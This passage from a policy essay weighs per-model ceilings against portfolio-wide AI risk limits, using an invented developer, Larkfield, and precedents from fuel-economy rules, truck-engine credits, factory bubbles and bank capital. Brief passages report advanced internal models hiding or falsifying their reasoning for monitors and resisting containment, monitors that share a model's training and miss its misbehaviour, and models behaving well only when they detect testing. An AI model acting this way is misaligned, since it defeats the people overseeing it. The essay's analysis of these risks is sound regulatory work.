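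Evidence of avoidance would be stronger if a developer used a team of models even though a single model was cheaper and worked better, and stronger still if the developer went back to the single model when the limit was relaxed.

### Harmless models and low prices

Releasing trivial models is the easiest way to lower a simple average. If the regulator instead weighted each model by usage, a developer could change its prices, as Ford did.

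For this example only, Larkfield's flagship has become more capable and now scores 12 points. Customers send it 20 million requests a day and send 80 million to the small model, which still scores 1. The average score, weighted by requests, is 3.2, just above a limit of 3. Larkfield makes the small model free, and requests to it rise to 100 million. The average falls to 2.8, although customers use the flagship as much as before.

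A discount on compact cars saves fuel by drawing some buyers away from larger ones. Someone who starts sorting email with a free AI model, by contrast, may use the developer's flagship model as much as before.

Developers already sell the range of products that diluting an average would require. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* that the model came in three variants, including OpenAI's most powerful model so far and its most affordable. OpenAI has customers who need the best model and others who want a cheap one. It can't have offered this range to dilute an average, because no law uses one.

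Regulators should interpret price changes with the same caution. When Google opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model to paying developers in November 2026, it charged $2 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $10 per million of output, with both prices due to double on 1 December, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Carbon was Google's most capable model, so this was a discount on the kind of product that mix shifting would make more expensive. Companies ordinarily use introductory offers to win customers. A regulator that introduced an average limit would have to look for price changes beyond these, and might find them by comparing developers near the limit with developers far below it.

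### Strong models kept inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This looks like how companies would respond to a law that applies only when they release a model.

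The reasons that Mills reports have little to do with regulation. Many employees doubt that anyone can safely release the models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees want to stop training new models altogether, which would make no sense if the aim were to get around a rule on releases. Others fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety and release too much.

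Current law also gives the companies little reason to hold a model back, because the paperwork for a release takes little effort. They would have much more reason to do so under the proposed MONITOR Act if approval took months.

Unreleased models can still be dangerous. Mills reports that they were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, which a rule on releases would not have required.

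Some people see a compromise in which developers keep their strongest models in-house and offer outsiders narrower products for business, science or mathematics. This could be sensible, because a customer who receives only a finished proof can't ask the model for help with a weapon. But it would also let a developer earn money from a model without releasing it. To address this, a law could cover any model whose work the company sells, even if customers can't use the model directly.

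Developers have also released models to selected customers first, for varying reasons. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the Trump administration's request. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with the government's export control directive. Government action clearly explains much of this, and neither company was exploiting a gap in a rule. OpenAI said it didn't want such government control to become the long-term default, but it also cited its own uncertainty about the model's risks as a reason for a gradual release.

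Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Carbon looks more like ordinary caution. On 28 October it gave the model only to selected cybersecurity defenders, and said it would gather feedback and improve safeguards before a broader release (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). If Google had restricted the model to avoid a rule on public releases, it would have had no reason to lift the restriction after 13 days.

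### Risk passed to customers and partners

A cap on what Larkfield itself trains and runs would give it an incentive to hand risky work to other companies. For example, Larkfield could sell its flagship with fewer safeguards and leave the companies that build products on it to add their own. Regulating those companies can make the problem worse if the rule is weak.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model, for example into a legal assistant. The developer first decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist then decides how much to add. They assume that a safer product earns more money, which the two companies share, and that each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

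In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally:

Developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's safety)²

Specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final product has a safety level of 0.5. The formulas give these results when a regulator sets a minimum:

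| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the specialist's product | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer's model and 1.00 for the final product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

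A minimum of 0.40 makes the final product less safe than it would be without the rule, even though the companies were already exceeding 0.40. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. A minimum of 0.30 has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far.

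Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, if only the specialist faces a minimum and both companies get a share of the revenue, there is always some weak minimum that backfires. Setting minimums for both companies can work much better. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

The paper is good evidence that the incentive can exist, but it contains no data on real companies. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is plausible for a legal assistant that makes fewer mistakes. But a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. If customers don't pay to prevent one, the developer may already be spending little on that kind of safety and have little to cut. The theory also concerns two companies, so it doesn't predict how Larkfield would divide its safety budget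 among its own models.

Risk can also move to a competitor without any agreement. If Larkfield withdrew a dangerous product to stay under its cap, a developer with room under its own cap could take over the customers, as Honda and Toyota did with buyers of large cars in Jacobsen's simulation. The competitors' fleets got only slightly worse there, but the effect could be larger in AI, where a company can serve many more customers by renting computers instead of building a factory.

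### What would count against these predictions

Costs and caution would lead developers to do many of these things whatever the law, so a count of small or unreleased models would be weak evidence of avoidance. A better test, like Jacobsen's, would compare developers close to a limit with developers well below it, before and after the limit changed. A general fall in computing costs should affect both groups, while avoidance should appear mainly among developers close to the limit. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, even a good comparison might be inconclusive.

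| Prediction | Evidence from cars | Strength of the case for AI | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an average weighted by use, developers make harmless models cheap so they can sell riskier ones | Jacobsen: Ford charged 4.6% more for compacts when it had a spare credit | Moderate; Ford's prices are real data, but no AI law uses such an average | Developers near the limit set prices just as those far below it do |
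| Under a simple average, developers release trivial models | Little; an extra car is expensive to build and needs a buyer | Moderate; based on arithmetic and low costs | Developers near the limit release no more small models than others |
| Under a per-model limit, developers use teams of small models or distilled ones | Indirect; Japanese carmakers adjusted cars' weights to reach easier classes | Weak; small models are attractive anyway | Developers don't switch to small models when a limit begins, or keep using them equally after it ends |
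| If rules begin at release, developers keep strong models internal for longer | Indirect; heavy SUVs escaped CAFE because they were outside its weight limit | Weak under today's laws, moderate if release needs slow approval | The delay before release doesn't grow, or grows equally where no such rule applies |
| Under a cap, risky work moves to partners, customers or competitors | Goulder and colleagues: 65–74% leakage between states; Jacobsen: competitors' cars became slightly less efficient | Moderate; the car figures are simulated, and the theory of backfiring rules is untested | Risky work outside the cap doesn't increase when the cap tightens |
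| Under a binding average or cap, developers use safety breakthroughs to take more risk elsewhere | Goulder and colleagues: better engines barely reduced leakage | Moderate; depends on the limit really constraining developers | Total risk falls well below the limit after a cheap safety method spreads |
| If rules cover only new models, old ones stay in use longer | Jacobsen and van Benthem: 13–16% of fuel savings lost through used cars | Weak to moderate; old models don't wear out, but better ones soon replace them | Developers and customers retire old models as quickly as before |
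| Developer-wide duties cause little shifting among a company's own models | None; CAFE has no close equivalent | Moderate if the duties cover every model, weak if they exempt some | Companies move risky work between their own models after such a duty begins |

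## Rules that limit each model and the whole portfolio

A limit on each model misses risk that builds up across models, while a limit on the portfolio's average lets a developer offset a dangerous model with a safe one. A law can set limits at both levels, so that each covers some of what the other misses. Regulators of truck engines, cars, factories and banks have all had to make limits at both levels work together, and AI regulators could easily repeat some of their mistakes.

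### Truck engines with a ceiling

Diesel engines in heavy trucks emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and fine particles. From model year 2027, the US standard is 35 milligrams of NOx per horsepower-hour of work. A manufacturer can meet it on average across its engine families (groups of similar engines) and can bank or sell credits much as under CAFE. But eCFR's *Criteria pollutant emission standards* caps every family at 65 milligrams in model years 2027 to 2030, and at 50 after that, however many credits the company has.

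Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 of engine A and 20,000 of engine B, and all of them do the same amount of work.

| Engine A | Engine B | Average | 2027 to 2030 | From 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg | 20 mg | 33.3 mg | Allowed | A is over the ceiling |
| 75 mg | 10 mg | 31.7 mg | A is over the ceiling | A is over the ceiling |
| 45 mg | 30 mg | 35 mg | Allowed | Allowed |

The ceiling forbids the second fleet, even though that fleet pollutes least in total. But the ceiling also means that nobody has to live beside a depot full of trucks that emit several times the standard, and that a manufacturer can't keep selling its dirtiest engine by offsetting it with clean ones.

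Under the rule, companies can average NOx emissions across engine families, but each family must meet the limits on soot, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without credits.

To earn or use credits, a manufacturer declares an emission limit for each engine family. That number becomes the family's legal limit in later tests, so a company that declares 20 milligrams has to build engines that meet it. Credits can offset emissions only within the same engine class, of which there are four, according to EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later Heavy-Duty Highway* (2026). Manufacturers also can't keep their emissions data confidential, whereas AI developers seldom publish even their training compute.

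Judge Rogers (2013), in *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*, recounts how Navistar missed the previous NOx standard. In 2001, the EPA ordered a 95 percent cut in NOx by 2010, to 200 milligrams. Most manufacturers met the standard by treating the exhaust with a chemical process. Navistar tried recirculating exhaust gas through the engine and failed, but it kept selling engines by using credits it had banked in earlier years. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that those engines emitted as much as 400 to 500 milligrams, when the ceiling was 500.

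In late 2011, Navistar warned the EPA that its credits were running out and that it would have to stop making its heaviest trucks in the United States unless it could pay a penalty instead. The EPA agreed to a penalty of up to $1,900 per engine. Navistar's competitors, which had paid to develop engines that met the standard, sued. A federal appeals court struck down first the temporary rule and then the final one, both times on procedural grounds. The second ruling hardly mattered, because Navistar had already announced in July 2012 that it was switching to its rivals' technology (FleetOwner, *EPA loses final legal battle over Navistar's EGR engines*).

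The ceiling worked here, limiting Navistar's engines to two and a half times the standard. The credits were less effective. They gave the company about two years to fix its engines, but it used those years to pursue a method that didn't work. This is only one company, and a less stubborn one might have made better use of the time.

The EPA counts only four credit trades between manufacturers since model year 2012, involving five companies and about 2,200 tonnes of NOx. Manufacturers evidently cared much more about moving credits within their own businesses, so a ban on trades between companies would have made little difference to them.

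The EPA may now let companies pay to exceed the ceiling. DieselNet's *US EPA proposes to relax 2027 emission requirements for heavy-duty engines* (2026) describes a July proposal under which a manufacturer could sell engines that emit up to 200 milligrams, three times the ceiling, for a penalty of at most about $6,800 per heavy engine. Congress authorised such penalties in 1977 because it feared that strict standards would drive slower companies out of the market. Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) reports that the EPA was still reviewing the proposal in mid-November. A ceiling works only if the government is willing to stop a large company from selling a product that exceeds it, and the government has twice looked for a way to avoid doing that with truck engines.

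### The minimum for domestic cars

CAFE's minimum for cars built in the United States is a weaker kind of backstop. Under the regulations on FindLaw, carmakers can't use bought or transferred credits to meet it. Suppose NHTSA projects an industry average of 40 mpg, which makes the minimum 92 percent of that, or 36.8 mpg. A carmaker with a footprint standard of 39 mpg and an average of 35.8 could buy credits for the gap between 36.8 and 39, but not for the 1 mpg below the minimum. At the old penalty rate of $14 per tenth of an mpg, it would owe $140 per car for that shortfall.

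Fiat Chrysler paid fines when its domestic cars fell below the minimum in the late 2010s, because buying credits could not have helped. But separating domestic from imported cars encourages companies to reclassify them. In the early 1990s, when the law already kept the two fleets apart, Ford used enough foreign parts in its large Crown Victoria sedan to make it count as an import, and could then average it with small cars from abroad.

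An AI law shouldn't copy how Congress set the minimum for fuel economy. That minimum follows NHTSA's forecast for the industry, so it can fall when the agency expects lower fuel economy. Similarly, a ceiling on AI risk that followed the industry average would rise as every developer's models became more dangerous.

### The bubble over a factory

In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered whether a pollution rule could apply to a plant as a whole instead of to each piece of equipment. The Clean Air Act required a permit for any new or modified major "source" of pollution in areas with bad air. In 1981, the EPA let states treat an entire plant as one source, as if it were under a single bubble. A company could then replace a boiler without a permit if the plant's total emissions didn't rise significantly.

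Suppose a plant has three boilers that emit 500, 300 and 200 tons a year. The owner replaces the smallest with a bigger boiler that emits 350 tons, and cuts the largest one's emissions to 350 tons. The total is still 1,000 tons, so the owner needs no permit. Without the bubble, the new boiler would have to meet the strictest achievable limit. If that limit were 100 tons, and the owner left the largest boiler alone, the plant would emit 900 tons. But the owner might decide a permit was too much trouble and keep the old boiler, in which case the plant would still emit 1,000 tons.

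The Court upheld the bubble because the law was ambiguous and the EPA's reading was reasonable, without deciding whether the bubble was good for the air. (In 2024 the Court abandoned the principle that made *Chevron* famous, that judges should defer to agencies on ambiguous laws, but it left its ruling on the bubble in place.) In 1989 the economists Robert Hahn and Gordon Hester estimated that companies had used this kind of offset between 5,000 and 12,000 times and saved between $500 million and $12 billion on pollution controls, with little effect on air quality either way. The ranges are wide because nobody had kept proper records.

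An engineer can predict a new boiler's emissions fairly well from its design, but a developer can't predict a new model's risk that way. Under a bubble, Larkfield could replace a 4-point flagship with a successor that it also rates at 4 and skip the review, even if the successor's true score were 9 and only the review would reveal it.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the Basel rules, set jointly by regulators from many countries, capital must be at least 8 percent of a bank's assets after weighting them by risk. This rule applies to the whole portfolio, so a bank with safer loans needs less capital. From 2004, the rules let large banks use their own risk models to calculate the weights.

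A bank needs $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan with a standard risk weight of 100 percent. If the bank's own model puts the weight at 40 percent, the bank needs only $3.2 million. This gives it a strong reason to prefer models that produce low risk weights.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared German banks' estimates with what borrowers later did, and found that the banks had systematically understated the risk of loans they assessed with their own models. The banks with the most to gain understated it more. Large banks benefited at the expense of small ones, which couldn't afford such models. Matthew Plosser and João Santos found in American data that when several banks shared a loan, those with less capital tended to report a lower risk. This is strong evidence because the loan was the same and only the banks' incentives differed.

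Regulators kept the models but put limits on them. Under the 2017 version of the rules, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. If the bank's whole business looked like the loan in the example, it would need $5.8 million of capital for each $100 million lent. A separate capital minimum of 3 percent applies regardless of risk weights. The rules also generally stop a bank from lending more than 25 percent of its core capital to any one borrower, however safe its other loans are.

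Of the four cases, this one is the most worrying and the closest to the problem with AI, where developers also assess their own models. Researchers caught the banks because borrowers often default, which provided thousands of outcomes to compare with the banks' estimates. An AI developer could understate the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of ten and go years without an event that contradicted its estimate.

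### A combined rule for AI

An AI law could borrow the parts that worked. Using Larkfield's invented risk points, it might have four provisions:

1. No model may score above 6, measured in the way the company actually uses it. Models that work as a team also get a score as a team. Nothing offsets an excess.
2. Duties on security, oversight and incident reporting cover every model the company trains, holds or uses, including internal models and any that a partner runs for it. How much work a model requires depends on its risk, so the email sorter might need only an entry in a register.
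3. Independent reviewers examine the company's total risk every year, and again whenever the scores add up to more than 12. They look for shared flaws and dangerous combinations. They can require more safeguards or delay a launch, but can't relax the ceiling.
4. There are no credits between models, years or companies.

As with engines, the score a developer declares for a model would become that model's legal limit. Larkfield might want to declare a low score to keep its total under 12, but the model would then have to stay within that score, which gives Larkfield a reason to be honest.

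The third provision is a review rather than a cap because estimates of total risk are too rough to establish whether a company has broken the law. Reviewers can notice that Larkfield trained two models on the same faulty data without knowing whether the total is 13 or 15.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal could accommodate a ceiling like this, although they don't endorse one. They would put any requirements for models inside broader rules on the developer's activities as a whole.

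Larkfield starts with scores of 4, 1 and 10. The costs below are the ones from the earlier comparison of its options.

| Response | Cost | Highest score counted | Total counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $0 | 10 | 15 | Over the ceiling |
| Release a harmless fourth model | $1 million | 10 | 16 | Over the ceiling |
| Have a partner run the research model | $10 million | 10 | 15 | Over the ceiling |
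| Replace it with a team of ten small models | $30 million | 10 | 15 | Over the ceiling |
| Make the research model safer | $100 million | 5 | 10 | Complies |
| Stop using the research model | Its work | 4 | 5 | Complies |

The three cheap ways to avoid paying the $100 million no longer work. Larkfield will pay it if the research model's work is worth more than that, and will otherwise give up the model.

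A year later, Larkfield wants to launch a coding model that scores 5. All four models are under the ceiling, but the total is now 15, so the reviewers come back. They find that the model Larkfield uses to monitor the research model had the same safety training as the research model, and might miss the same kinds of misbehaviour. They delay the launch until Larkfield has a differently trained monitor. A per-model rule would have allowed the launch.

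### How well it would hold up

The design prevents dilution because it uses a total rather than an average. Each extra model adds to that total and brings the next review closer.

Limiting both each model and the whole portfolio makes relabelling less useful, because the ceiling and the duties apply whether Larkfield calls something a new model, an update or an internal tool. But the law still needs lighter duties for harmless products, so Larkfield would want as many of its models as possible classified as harmless. Regulators could test a few randomly chosen models from this group each year, which would catch some misclassifications and discourage others.

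The law could cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or that spends $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Once Larkfield is covered, the rules would apply to its research model even though training it took only 8 × 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that if companies game a compute threshold, regulators will spend their time auditing training runs without making anyone safer. Under this law, regulators would have to determine whether a company had crossed the compute threshold at most once, and not at all if the company plainly spends enough to be covered.

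The ceiling would apply to internal use as soon as staff or other AI systems began to use a model for real work. Violations would be hard to detect because a company could hide a model from the regulator for some time, though a large training run leaves evidence in computing logs, electricity bills and the memories of the people who worked on it. Protecting whistleblowers would probably do more to expose hidden models than adding another reporting form.

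Several dangers remain. A small firm below both triggers could build a dangerous model cheaply. Somebody could combine Larkfield's flagship with another developer's free model, a possibility that reviewers at both companies might miss. If ten developers each had a total of 10 points, the country would face 100, and no provision limits that combined total. Larkfield could still use a safety breakthrough to offset the added risk of a more capable flagship.

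If Larkfield or a thief published the flagship's parameters, the safeguards that had kept the model's score at 4 would no longer count. The regulator should therefore score a model without its safeguards before the developer publishes its parameters. For theft, the law has to rely on the security duties, because the regulator can't know beforehand when a theft will happen.

Wrong scores would do the most damage. If a model behaves well because it can tell it is being tested, it scores below the ceiling for each model, the portfolio's total looks low, and reviewers have no reason to re-examine it. Monitoring and security would still offer some protection, which is a good argument for duties that don't depend on a score.

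### Objections

Much of the same evidence would serve both the per-model and portfolio rules, which partly answers developers' fair objection to two layers of regulation. A truck manufacturer, for example, declares one emissions number for each engine family, and the EPA uses it for both the ceiling and the average. A company with a single model could file a single report. Duplication between governments is a bigger problem. California, New York, Illinois and the EU might each want their own tests, and combining per-model and portfolio rules would not reduce that duplication unless those governments agreed to accept one another's results.

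The cost would burden smaller firms most. If testing a frontier model properly cost $5 million, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. The ban on credits also removes a source of income that helped Tesla challenge bigger companies. Governments could pay for the tests with a levy on developers' revenue. They shouldn't raise the ceiling for small firms, because a dangerous model does the same harm whoever made it. For the same reason, an AI law shouldn't copy the penalties that let a struggling engine maker keep selling.

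The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the government's lack of technical staff and think regulation's main task, for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. A ceiling is easier for a regulator to apply than offsetting, since it requires one judgement about one model, but that judgement can still be wrong. Suppose a score could be off by 2 points in either direction. To be sure that nothing above 6 gets through, the regulator would have to refuse any model scoring above 4. Larkfield's flagship would just pass. Its repaired research model, at 5, would fail after $100 million of work, even though it may well be safe enough.

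That would be unfair to Larkfield, but it would give the company a good reason to pay for more accurate tests. A legislature could start with the company-wide duties and the reviews, and at first apply the ceiling only to the few dangers that evaluators can already test for reasonably well. It might then never extend the ceiling to other dangers, or might take as long as NHTSA took to change its definition of a light truck.

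Truck engines provide some support for the claim that developers need flexibility to offer their most useful models. According to the EPA, Daimler's North American truck business had banked about 17,600 tonnes of NOx credits by the end of model year 2024. It earned them by certifying engines with emissions below the existing limit before the 2027 standard took effect. The EPA designed these credits to get cleaner engines on the road early. Some of those engines might have been just as clean without the credits, but probably not all.

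Suppose an AI model from Larkfield scores 9 because it is extremely good at finding flaws in software, and banks and hospitals want to use it to fix their own systems. Offsetting would allow this only if Larkfield sold enough harmless products. It would be better to judge the model by how people will use it. If Larkfield keeps the model on its own computers and gives access only to defenders it has checked, the score might fall to 5. If the score stays above 6 and the government still thinks the benefits are worth the risk, the law could allow a public exception for that model, with an end date. Exceptions can become routine, as the EPA's proposal suggests, but a government that is strict about them will sometimes block a model that would have done more good than harm.

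### Where offsetting makes sense

The case for flexibility is much stronger when the harm is minor, frequent and easy to measure. Suppose Larkfield's flagship and small model both process invoices. The small model handles 8 million a day and gets 10 per 100,000 wrong. The flagship handles 2 million a day and gets 30 per 100,000 wrong, because customers send it the complicated ones. Together they make 1,400 mistakes a day, or 14 per 100,000 invoices.

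Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 12. Larkfield can bring its average down to 12 by preventing 200 mistakes a day, which would cost $1 million on the small model or $4 million on the flagship. If the limit applies to the average, Larkfield spends the $1 million, and customers are as well off overall as if it had spent the $4 million. If the limit applies to each model, Larkfield must cut the flagship's error rate by more than half. The easiest way may be to refuse complicated invoices, which would leave the customers who most need help without any.

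Inspectors could also check the result with a random sample. A million invoices would contain about 140 mistakes, enough to estimate the true rate at roughly 12 to 16 per 100,000. But inspectors would learn almost nothing about the chance of a catastrophe from a million harmless answers.

The truck-engine rules are a good template for this. Larkfield could offset mistakes only between models that do the same kind of job, so a free email sorter wouldn't improve its record on invoices. A ceiling for each model of, say, 40 mistakes per 100,000 would protect the customers who depend on the worse model, and Larkfield could compensate those it let down. Neither offsets nor compensation would help Larkfield meet the 6-point limit on dangerous models, just as a truck manufacturer can't use its NOx credits to sell an engine that emits too much soot.
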